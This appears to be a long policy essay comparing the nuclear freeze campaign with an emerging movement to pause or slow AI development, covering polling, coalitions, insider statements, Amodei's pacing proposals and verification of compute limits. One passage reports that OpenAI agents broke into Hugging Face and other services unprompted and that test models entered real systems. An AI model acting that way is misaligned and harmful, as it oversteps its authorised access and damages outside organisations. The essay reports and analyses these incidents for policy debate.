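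The list of partners is short, and most of them come from one side of politics. It grew from 18 to 22 before the walkout (Irreplaceable) and includes the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement, Public Citizen and one large union, National Nurses United. It includes no major religious body, although Maar, whom Lovely cites, concludes that religious groups were the most significant backers of disarmament.

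AI campaigners seem to have done best at the ballot box. In November 2026, voters approved measures including a ban on data centre construction in Ohio, a 180-day moratorium in Maine and a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. These measures impose real restrictions, whereas the 1982 nuclear freeze referenda only advised the government. But it would be easy to misread the results as support for an AI freeze, because people were voting about buildings, while those who backed the nuclear freeze were voting for what the campaign wanted.

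The Talking Points Memo article came from survey researchers who had polled 1,000 American adults about data centres that August and found that 65 per cent opposed having one built in their community. Asked why, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent their utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a general distrust of AI and the industry. Most people who vote against data centres may therefore have no opinion on whether OpenAI should train another model.

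### Support and salience

More Americans dislike AI than like it. In an NBC poll in early 2026, 26 per cent had a positive impression of it and 46 per cent a negative one. That was a worse balance than for ICE, the immigration enforcement agency (Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*). In another survey, 71 per cent expected AI to lead to job losses. Eight in ten support regulation even if it slows innovation (Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington*). In Britain, 72 per cent told the Ada Lovelace Institute that laws would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in 2023.

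These figures are about as favourable as those for the nuclear freeze. But they measure which side people take, and the nuclear freeze had that kind of support before most Americans had heard of the campaign. A poll on regulation is also a weak guide to support for an AI freeze, because someone who wants safety tests or rules for children's chatbots can favour regulation and still oppose a halt.

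Salience is harder to win than support, and the two don't always move together. Lovely reports that when Gallup asked Americans in December 1983 to name the country's most important problem, 24 per cent named nuclear war. It was the top answer, and its share was nearly four times what it had been in July. Support for a freeze barely moved in those years. Lovely credits the rise in concern to *The Day After*, a film ABC had shown days before the survey began. A freeze activist ran the film's publicity without ABC's knowledge. The film is a plausible cause, but the first American missiles were also arriving in Western Europe, and Soviet negotiators had just walked out of arms talks.

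The timing of public concern about nuclear war should worry AI campaigners, because it peaked after the Senate had rejected the freeze and while press coverage of the campaign was falling. Eleven months later, Reagan won 49 states. The organisers had not caused the peak and could not sustain it. PauseAI's sign-ups also rise with each frightening story. To keep those people, a movement needs to give them something to do when AI is not in the news, as the freeze campaign did for a time with local petitions and town meetings.

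### Whether a movement would distort safety policy

*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published by Anton Leicht in September 2025, makes the most detailed case against a movement. Leicht, who writes about AI policy and takes the risks seriously, argues that a popular movement needs a fixed demand, but good AI policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a limit on the computing power used to train a model, would already be asking for something unworkable. Changing the demand feels like betrayal to members and leads to splits. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits, but members of an AI movement couldn't tell whether they were winning, because they couldn't observe the risk of extinction falling.

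Leicht expects people with other priorities to take over a movement with these weaknesses. He thinks most of those who join will be angry about jobs, inequality or technology companies, and that when the safety advocates run out of clear demands, these more popular causes will take over. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with laws that do little for safety. He prefers narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-made child abuse images.

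The nuclear freeze campaign offers some support for his view, since its leaders lost backing in Congress when they toughened their demand in December 1983. But his objection about outdated limits applies less to an AI freeze, which would cover whatever comes next without needing a numerical limit. A freeze may therefore suit a fast-changing technology better than a detailed rule. Someone would still have to decide which new systems count as more capable, however, and that raises the same difficulty.

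Leicht also warns that a mass movement could look fake. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. He thinks politicians listened to opponents of the proposal because they believed the opposition was genuine, and that they would discount it if they could trace it to funders who care about AI safety.

Opponents have since tried this with Humans First, a group that calls itself a conservative movement. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (July 2026) repeated a Fox News finding that the group's first employees were staff of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, which had also lent it money. The article also claimed that Green Party and Democratic activists are behind the group. Townhall is a partisan outlet, and its evidence for this claim is thin, mainly a few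 local organisers and some protest signs. The link to the Center for AI Safety is better supported because it rests on incorporation papers.

Reagan made a much worse charge against the nuclear freeze, that foreign agents had helped to start it, yet support held up in the polls. Voters also approved limits on data centres four months after the Humans First story. But Leicht worries that politicians may privately decide that a crowd represents nobody, and neither case settles whether they do.

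His critics make two replies. One, quoted in *contra leicht on ai pauses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that an anti-AI movement is forming whether he likes it or not, so people who care about safety should join it and try to steer it. This is a persuasive argument that a movement will exist, but it does not show that safety advocates would steer it.

The other reply is that quiet influence has not worked well enough to be worth protecting. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists what insiders achieved, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and parts of the European Union's AI Act. But Trump cancelled the order, and European governments moved to weaken and delay the Act. In 2025 investors and an OpenAI founder backed a campaign fund of more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry, and its opposition helped to weaken state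 laws in California and New York. Experts cannot match that money, so they may need the support of voters. The campaign against the Sentinel missile defence is a fair precedent, because the scientists who opposed it made little progress until suburban residents gave senators a reason to listen.

### A freeze that binds only one side

Rothman rejects the nuclear freeze campaign as a model, agreeing with Krauthammer that the freeze was bad policy. Lovely's case can still hold if that is true, because it depends on the campaign's influence on Reagan, not on the merits of a freeze. But the objection is serious for AI campaigners who want an actual freeze, not just a change of tone.

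Forsberg insisted on a bilateral halt because she knew Americans would reject one that bound only their own country. Support did collapse when pollsters described a freeze that would leave the Soviet Union ahead. Opponents of AI regulation already argue that slowing down would let China get ahead. Trump has called people who want a slowdown "treasonists", and Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that hasty regulation would mean losing the race.

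This argument applies to the November lawsuit, since all five defendants are American companies. Aroneanu answers that a pause need not weaken the United States if Washington negotiates an agreement with Beijing, but he wants the new Congress to begin by freezing new development. If the domestic freeze came first, it would be unilateral until China signed. "Freeze AI Now" does not mention China, whereas "bilateral" was one of the three words Forsberg used to describe her goal. A poll that asked Americans about a freeze with and without Chinese participation would show more about the campaign's prospects than more polls on whether they like AI.

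### Capture by one party

In the midterm elections of November 2026, Democrats won control of Congress, and many of them had campaigned against data centres. Among opponents of data centres in the August survey, 48 per cent planned to vote for their local Democratic candidate for the House and 25 per cent for the Republican. Opposition to data centres was still linked to voting Democratic after the researchers controlled for party and ideology. Democrats therefore have reason to think that data centres changed some people's votes, though the survey does not prove it. Within two weeks of the election, a Democratic group had begun a new effort on voters' worries about AI, looking ahead to the 2028 presidential election (ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026)).

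The freeze also became partisan. In 1980 it won in most of the Massachusetts towns that voted for Reagan, but by 1984 every major candidate for the Democratic nomination had endorsed it. When Mondale lost, the freeze seemed to have lost too. Lovely reports that Kehler later regretted aligning the campaign with politicians who had supported it only because they were dissatisfied with Reagan.

An alliance with one party also has benefits. The nuclear freeze campaign influenced policy mostly through a Democratic House that could withhold money for the MX missile. But Congress has less power over AI companies, which don't depend on it for their budgets. A new law would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses, so campaigners need Republican support until at least 2029.

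Some Republicans could be recruited. Just over half of those in the August survey opposed a local data centre, and in September the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon spoke at the same Washington gathering against the power of technology "oligarchs". Felix de Simone of PauseAI's American branch says that climate change became polarised and that his movement must avoid this "at all costs". But supporters on the right have their own demands. Humans First has published an "America First" platform that includes export controls and visa restrictions (Gold (2026), in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*), and it is hard to see how these would help win an agreement with Beijing.

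### Threats and violence

In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from an activist said to be a senior member of the group Stop AI. In April 2026 a 20-year-old threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The attacker had joined a PauseAI chat group and written about extinction risk, according to jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots*. That month someone also fired shots into an Indianapolis politician's home in protest at data centre plans.

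PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, and both it and Stop AI condemned violence after the 2025 threat. Anyone can join a chat group, so the connection to the attack on Altman's home reveals little about the organisation, but opponents look for such connections. Studies of other movements suggest that militants can help moderates by drawing attention to an issue. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group, gives the example of Insulate Britain. Its members blocked roads and were widely disliked, but home insulation became a prominent issue and more moderate groups won changes in policy. Leicht replies that this works only when the public can tell militants from moderates. Few people know the difference between Stop AI, PauseAI and a policy institute, especially when some share funders.

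Campaigners disagree more about peaceful lawbreaking than about violence. In August a protester went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters, and in November police arrested five people at a protest over the financial risks of Anthropic's share offering (Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*). Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, calls such direct action "extremely counterproductive" because it lets the companies call their critics criminals.

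Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, notes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. Fournes's reasoning explains this gap better than a sceptic's conclusion that advocates don't quite believe what they say, and the nuclear freeze campaign supports it. Support from Catholic bishops helped protect that deliberately middle-class campaign from the charge of radicalism. AI campaigners don't yet have equivalent backing, so an attack by one stranger can damage their reputation more.

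### Extinction, jobs and data centres

Irreplaceable combines many different concerns about AI. Its recruiting page promises that people will not give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives", and the signs outside OpenAI included "Water For People, Not Data Centers". A good argument for this approach is that few people will march over a danger they find hard to imagine, while many already worry about their work or their children. The forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* recommends opening with the principle that everyone should have a say in decisions that bind everyone.

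Some safety advocates object that the other complaints are partly wrong. Understanding AI agrees that activists greatly exaggerate how much water data centres use. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expects that in an alliance, people who misunderstand the situation would drown out the case for safety. The post *ai safety needs a different kind of movement* answers that correcting people about data centres loses more goodwill than it is worth, because it sounds like contempt for the uneducated. This may be right as a tactic, but a movement that asks the public to trust its experts on extinction risks losing that trust if it knowingly lets false claims about water stand.

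The nuclear freeze suggests how a movement can combine causes. Pacifists, budget hawks and bishops backed it for different reasons, and the organisers asked them to support one proposal without having to agree on why. An AI freeze can likewise include a nurse worried about her job and a researcher worried about extinction, provided both want the same halt. New York's democratic socialists, who agree that the industry is bad but disagree about why (Capelouto (2026), *How AI divided New York's democratic socialists*), could join on the same terms.

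It is less clear that opponents of data centres want that halt. Their nearest predecessors are the residents who fought Sentinel in 1969, many of whom only wanted the missiles moved elsewhere, which Nixon did. A company refused permission in one county can also build in another, and Understanding AI doubts that activists who have stopped a local project will stay involved in the larger argument. *How Data Center Organizers Do Their Work, and Where It Goes Next* (Totoni, Gustafson and Jackson, 2026), which draws on interviews with people in these fights, describes groups of neighbours who are winning town by town and now struggling to carry the issue to state and federal government.

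A broad coalition can also run into trouble in Congress. Brad Carson, who co-founded an Anthropic-backed group that lobbies for AI regulation, thinks supporters may have to compromise with Republicans over whether a bill covers only catastrophic dangers, such as biological weapons, or also chatbots for children and the companies' legal liability. A coalition that recruited parents by promising to protect their children could have to drop that promise to get the votes for a safety law.

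## Scientists and employees as a source of pressure on AI companies

AI companies can ignore a march more easily than a warning from their own researchers. Scientists helped lead the campaigns against the Sentinel and SDI missile defense programs, but most of them worked at universities or public laboratories and would not have profited from the programs. Many of the people who now warn about AI work for the companies that build it and own shares in them. They have better information than outsiders and could halt the work by refusing to do it, but they may also get rich if it continues.

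### Four statements

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, organised the pause letter of 2023 and the 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Both called for a halt. Between the two, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on extinction. Employees of the AI companies signed the fourth statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

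| Date | Statement | Prominent signers | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Bengio, Hinton, Steve Bannon | Ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it |
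| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive | US support for international work on tools to slow automated AI research |

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign either call for a halt, and none of the three companies paused in 2023. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, still thinks the pause letter made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he compares using the models of that time to study the dangers of AI to experimenting on bacteria to study human psychology.

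The July statement attracted so many insiders partly because its demand was mild. The signers wanted the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz admired this because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether the time to act had come. The signers did disagree, and according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

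Leo Szilard also softened his 1945 petition to win more signatures. The statement's web page listed 1,171 names at one point, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 by early August. The signatures are good evidence of alarm inside the companies, but much weaker evidence that the signers want their employers to slow down.

The statement also put little pressure on those employers. The signers addressed the US government rather than their own companies. Amodei signed it himself, and OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, CNN), whereas officials in 1945 kept lists of who had signed Szilard's petition. One signer, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, added that he would like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for Washington.

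### Resignations

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and wrote that the company and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but important current staff agreeing in public was new, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

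Coxon's warning was a well-placed person's forecast, not a claim to have uncovered wrongdoing. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but that he feared what the pressure to win would do later (Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*). Outsiders therefore have less to check than in earlier disputes. The Union of Concerned Scientists had the Atomic Energy Commission's own documents on reactor failures, and its opponents could check its figures on SDI, whereas much of the evidence about the most advanced AI models is inside the companies. The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July, did more to make these warnings credible because people outside the company could see that it had happened.

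The resignations coincided with a sharp rise in attention. *AISN #81*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, recorded a surge of public interest in AI risk after Coxon's post (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Senator Sanders announced a bill to pause AI development. Days later, on 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

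Coxon probably affected the timing of the executives' statements more than their content, because the executives had other reasons for what they said. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack and how quickly AI was helping to build its successors. Sam Altman had already said in July that the attack forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and that the industry might have to slow down (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

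Researchers who leave have also made different choices about what to do next. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had lost out to impressive products, and then joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI a month earlier, joined a campaign to protect employees who speak out about the risks. HuffPost's *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»* lists ten such departures and points out that these people are not a single group with a common demand. Josh Engels turned down offers from OpenAI and Anthropic when he left Google DeepMind for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models (The Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*).

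### Amodei's proposals

Amodei took his phrase from the employees' statement, but he was careful to say that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His September plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
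3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises its five parts: risk assessments, independent tests that could lead the government to block a model, evaluators inside the companies, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build the next one, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities.

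David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which a powerful company shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a giant with one family of models can absorb, but a small firm that adapts many models for business customers cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In September he had told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, without asking for anything in return, and said that lawsuits over defective products should discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

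Parts of the plan fit the charge of capture. Anthropic had already committed itself to the first step, so a law requiring it would place a greater burden on its rivals. But other parts are hard to explain this way. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even if they have followed the rules, and he wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws (both positions are quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company trying to protect itself would usually ask for the opposite. The waiting period would also fall most heavily on companies whose models are good enough to help build better ones, including Anthropic.

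Sacks's objection about small firms depends on which models a law covers. Amodei describes his proposal as legislation for frontier AI, and a law that covered only the most capable models would not affect most small firms. But some safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify, and Sacks's objection would be much stronger against a law that covered those too.

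Critics on the left think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Sanders to ban superintelligence, replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." The companies had signed an accord at the White House on 29 September to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen note that by early December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

Companies have found even the voluntary steps hard to carry out in full. Mowshowitz writes that evaluators have not received all the access they were promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. However, Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls this delay substantial because American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

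### Shares and grants

The physicists who boycotted SDI gave up the chance of a research grant, whereas AI employees can have large personal shareholdings at stake. For *'I'm just stuck'*, Roytburg (2026) interviewed a researcher who had worked at OpenAI for eight months and still held $700,000 of its shares. Senior staff and founders own far more.

This money could bias employees in two directions. They have a reason to play down the danger, since a ban would destroy the value of their shares. They may also have a reason to exaggerate it, because a product that could end the world sounds extremely powerful. Merchant (2026) argues in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* that this story leaves Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that even if Amodei is sincere, he should not set the pace, because his company was winning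 the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he wrote.

Investors do not seem to have taken the warnings as advertising. Digi24's *Motivele pentru care cercetătorii în domeniul AI continuă să construiască sisteme* reports that Brad Gerstner, whose firm has invested in both companies, dismissed the fears as nonsense, and that people on Wall Street could not understand why Anthropic's staff would say such things just before a share offering. But the warnings did not frighten buyers away, and in November Anthropic held the largest initial public offering in history, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

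Insiders' sacrifices are better evidence of their sincerity than their demands. A company that wanted to entrench its lead would ask for rules that bind everyone, but so would an honest one that feared falling behind if it slowed down alone. Coxon left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, so his warning deserves more trust than a signature on a statement that the signer's employer supports. Anthropic's six-week delay was also a real sacrifice, though a small one for a company that could expect to keep its lead.

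Defenders of the insiders reply that nobody else knows enough. Outside physicists could work out from published facts how many satellites a missile shield would need, but outsiders cannot calculate how a secret AI model will behave. This is a good reason to listen to employees, and also a reason to want independent evaluators who can check employees' claims and are free to publish their findings.

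### Talks between American and Chinese scientists

The nearest equivalent to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. Bengio, Hinton and Russell have met Chinese scientists at its meetings, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, and the participants issue joint statements. In Beijing in March 2024, they said that cooperation between scientists and governments had helped to avert nuclear catastrophe in the Cold War. They also agreed on "red lines", including that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval. Self-improving AI was the main worry in *Pacing the Frontier* two years later. The scientists had raised it earlier, but the idea was already old, and there is no evidence that it reached the companies through these meetings.

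The theory behind Pugwash requires participants who can take ideas to their leaders. The Chinese side has some, including Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who joined the dialogue in Venice in 2024. Since 2019 she has also led Tsinghua's side of talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The best-known Western participants are academics with no obvious route to Trump. His adviser Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Pugwash had a similar imbalance in its first years, until Washington and London became interested in an agreement and began sending advisers.

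The US government has shown only limited interest so far. On 22 September Trump told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. But that month his administration also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praises in a footnote. The two governments can evidently talk about accidents without scientists as go-betweens. Officials have not been willing to discuss whether both countries would be safer if they slowed down, so scientists would be more useful there.

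The companies' proposals make that conversation harder. American physicists could tell Soviet colleagues why limits on missile defence would benefit the Soviet Union. Amodei wants a slowdown that preserves "the United States' lead in AI", along with tighter controls on chip sales to China. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called this an attempt to keep America's monopoly. A Chinese scientist could hardly recommend such a plan to Beijing. Independent academics are freer to propose something both sides could accept, but they don't control the leading American models, so they would have to persuade the companies as well as two governments.

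### Refusing to do the work

Employees of AI companies have much more power to stop work than the scientists who boycotted SDI, whose boycott never left the programme short of researchers. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* include OpenAI's chief scientist, its chief research officer and several of Anthropic's founders. If they and their teams stopped work, frontier development would slow immediately.

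Even the threat of losing staff can change a company's behaviour. Amodei says that when a safety practice attracts recruits to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He has an incentive to say this because it justifies Anthropic's decision to compete, but his account is plausible in an industry that depends on a few specialists.

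So far employees have mostly refused one at a time, and a company can replace one person. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said in September that developers carry on despite the danger because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise get ahead. Both superpowers kept building missiles for the second reason.

Whole companies have the same problem. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own companies to refuse the same uses. Both companies were reportedly already negotiating for the work Anthropic had turned down (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). The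 letter put more direct pressure on employers than *Pacing the Frontier* did, because the signers named something they wanted their companies to refuse.

Employees could avoid acting alone by signing a pledge that took effect only when enough people at several companies had joined. This would resemble Forsberg's bilateral freeze, but it would leave out Chinese developers, and highly paid staff would have to risk far more than a grant. They may also have limited time to try it. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and a walkout would do less harm to a company that needs fewer researchers.

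## Differences between nuclear weapons and AI that decide which lessons carry over

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history as a guide to AI. These works cover the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Protest is not among the subjects, so these researchers have paid little attention to the precedent that campaigners like best.

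Hatz found that authors use the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in three ways: to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn from what failed, and to make bold proposals easier to discuss. They also report that the comparison is limited because AI is software with many uses, private companies develop it, it changes quickly, and people disagree about its dangers more than they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. Nobody can rerun nuclear history without a particular treaty or movement to see what difference it made.

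Hatz argues that the comparison holds despite these differences because none of the three uses requires AI to be much like nuclear weapons. But campaigners also use the history to predict that a mass movement could change AI policy, as one changed nuclear policy. That prediction requires the two cases to be alike, at least in whatever made the nuclear movements work.

### Visible harm and forecast harm

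People could measure the harm from atmospheric nuclear tests. A fisherman died, and strontium-90 turned up in children's teeth. Nobody can yet measure the worst harm people fear from AI, which is losing control of it. This difference weakens the lesson of the 1963 test ban more than the lesson of the freeze campaign, which also warned of a future harm. When Forsberg published her Call, nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war for 35 years, but everyone knew what one bomb had done to Hiroshima. AI campaigners have no comparable example.

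Harrison, writing in 2023, thought that such "warning shots" had helped most successful protests against technologies, but found an exception in genetically modified crops. European opinion turned against them between 1996 and 1999 without any disaster involving the crops. The triggers included mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Campaigners talked about injustice more than risk, and by 1999 Europe had in effect stopped approving new crops. This is encouraging for AI campaigners, but Europeans gave up very little by rejecting the crops, because they could go on eating ordinary food.

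AI has since had something like a warning shot. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case. Senator Sanders's office cited these incidents as a reason to halt advanced AI. Amodei warned in September that stronger agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to 12 months (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

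The break-ins confirmed part of the forecast, because AI agents attacked outsiders when nobody had told them to. But the targets were organisations that most people never deal with, so the break-ins are more like fallout measured at a distant monitoring station than fallout found in a child's tooth. Polls on the country's most important problem could show how much this matters. If more people name AI after an incident and still name it after the news coverage stops, a movement can probably grow without an event like Hiroshima. If concern drops back each time, campaigners may have to wait for harm that ordinary people feel.

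### A product that people use

Hardly anyone outside the armed forces had a use for a warhead, so most people gave up nothing by supporting a nuclear freeze. More than a billion people use AI, so support for an AI freeze could be less firm than support for the nuclear one, which 72 per cent backed. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects the problem to grow as work, armies and daily life come to depend on AI, because people will be more aware of what they lose through restraint and investors will have spent heavily on the assumption that models keep improving.

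A freeze on more capable models need not take away the ones people already have. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would let people keep using current AI and would allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars. People would lose only future benefits, such as better medical research. That loss could be serious, but people tend to fight harder to keep a tool they use every day than to get one they have never had.

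Widespread use has not made Americans want faster progress in AI. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October 2026 poll in which 64 per cent, including at least half of each party's supporters, said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. But the question did not mention any downside to slowing down, and support for the nuclear freeze had depended heavily on how pollsters described it. Pollsters could ask regular users whether they would accept a halt that kept today's tools but delayed new medicines by five years. If most said yes, AI's popularity would be a small obstacle.

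### Companies in place of governments

The freeze campaign worked mainly through Congress's control of weapons budgets, which campaigners cannot use to influence AI companies. A company that stops work may also lose customers to a rival within weeks.

The US government can still act against a company quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for everyone except US nationals. The order lasted about 18 days, according to AI Central's *Tug-of-War*, and did not need a vote in Congress. It also showed that customers can switch to competitors when a restriction covers only one company. At least one American start-up, Lindy, moved all its traffic to a Chinese model during the ban. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, American firms' use of Chinese models rose from about 11 per cent before February to over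 30 per cent. Low prices explain some of that rise, so it was not all due to the ban.

Companies can also lobby against limits. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy group, says Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one bill (Common Dreams). The bill would have overridden some state AI laws and allowed the government to block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. These limits are far weaker than those Amodei asks for in his essays.

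Harrison argues that protesters have beaten corporate lobbies before, citing the more than $140 million that biotechnology companies spent on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. But they spent it in the United States, where modified crops spread widely, so the figure is weak evidence that protesters in Europe overcame heavy lobbying. Germany is a better example, because its government decided to close the country's nuclear power stations after the 2011 Fukushima accident even though a law passed the year before had promised energy companies about €73 billion in extra profits. By then the Green party was threatening the government in state elections.

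AI companies also need land and electricity, which gives local campaigners some power over them. Opponents blocked or delayed about 75 data centre projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. Bullock suggests testing how much private ownership matters by writing the strong federal bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. If the companies fight such a bill and defeat it despite public support, ownership is a bigger obstacle than the nuclear precedent suggests.

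### What an AI freeze would have to name

Forsberg named things that the two governments could mostly count, such as missiles, bombers and test explosions, although warhead production would have been hard to check. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar, is the nearest equivalent for AI in Congress, but it names a capability instead. It would outlaw any system that can match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. It would also dissolve offending companies, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

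Current models already match experts at many tasks, so a court might decide that the bill's definition of superintelligence covers products now on sale. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a narrower version, under which a system must exceed people across "most domains". Under either version, regulators might not discover that a model was illegal until after a company had trained it. The bill has some support inside the industry, including from a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). But the day before the bill's launch, President Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence."

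A freeze that inspectors could check would have to name something more concrete.

| What the freeze limits | What inspectors would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Computing work done at known data centres | Better methods need less computing each year |
| Chips | How many exist and where they are | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Releases | Which models companies sell or publish | Companies can keep developing in private |
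| Internal use | Code, experiments and staff inside companies | Useful research can fit on a few chips |

Training runs are the closest match to missile tests. Scher and colleagues would ban runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those that take between 10²² and 10²⁴. This limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Other proposals are much looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals. Four of them set a ceiling, and the highest ceiling was a thousand times the lowest.

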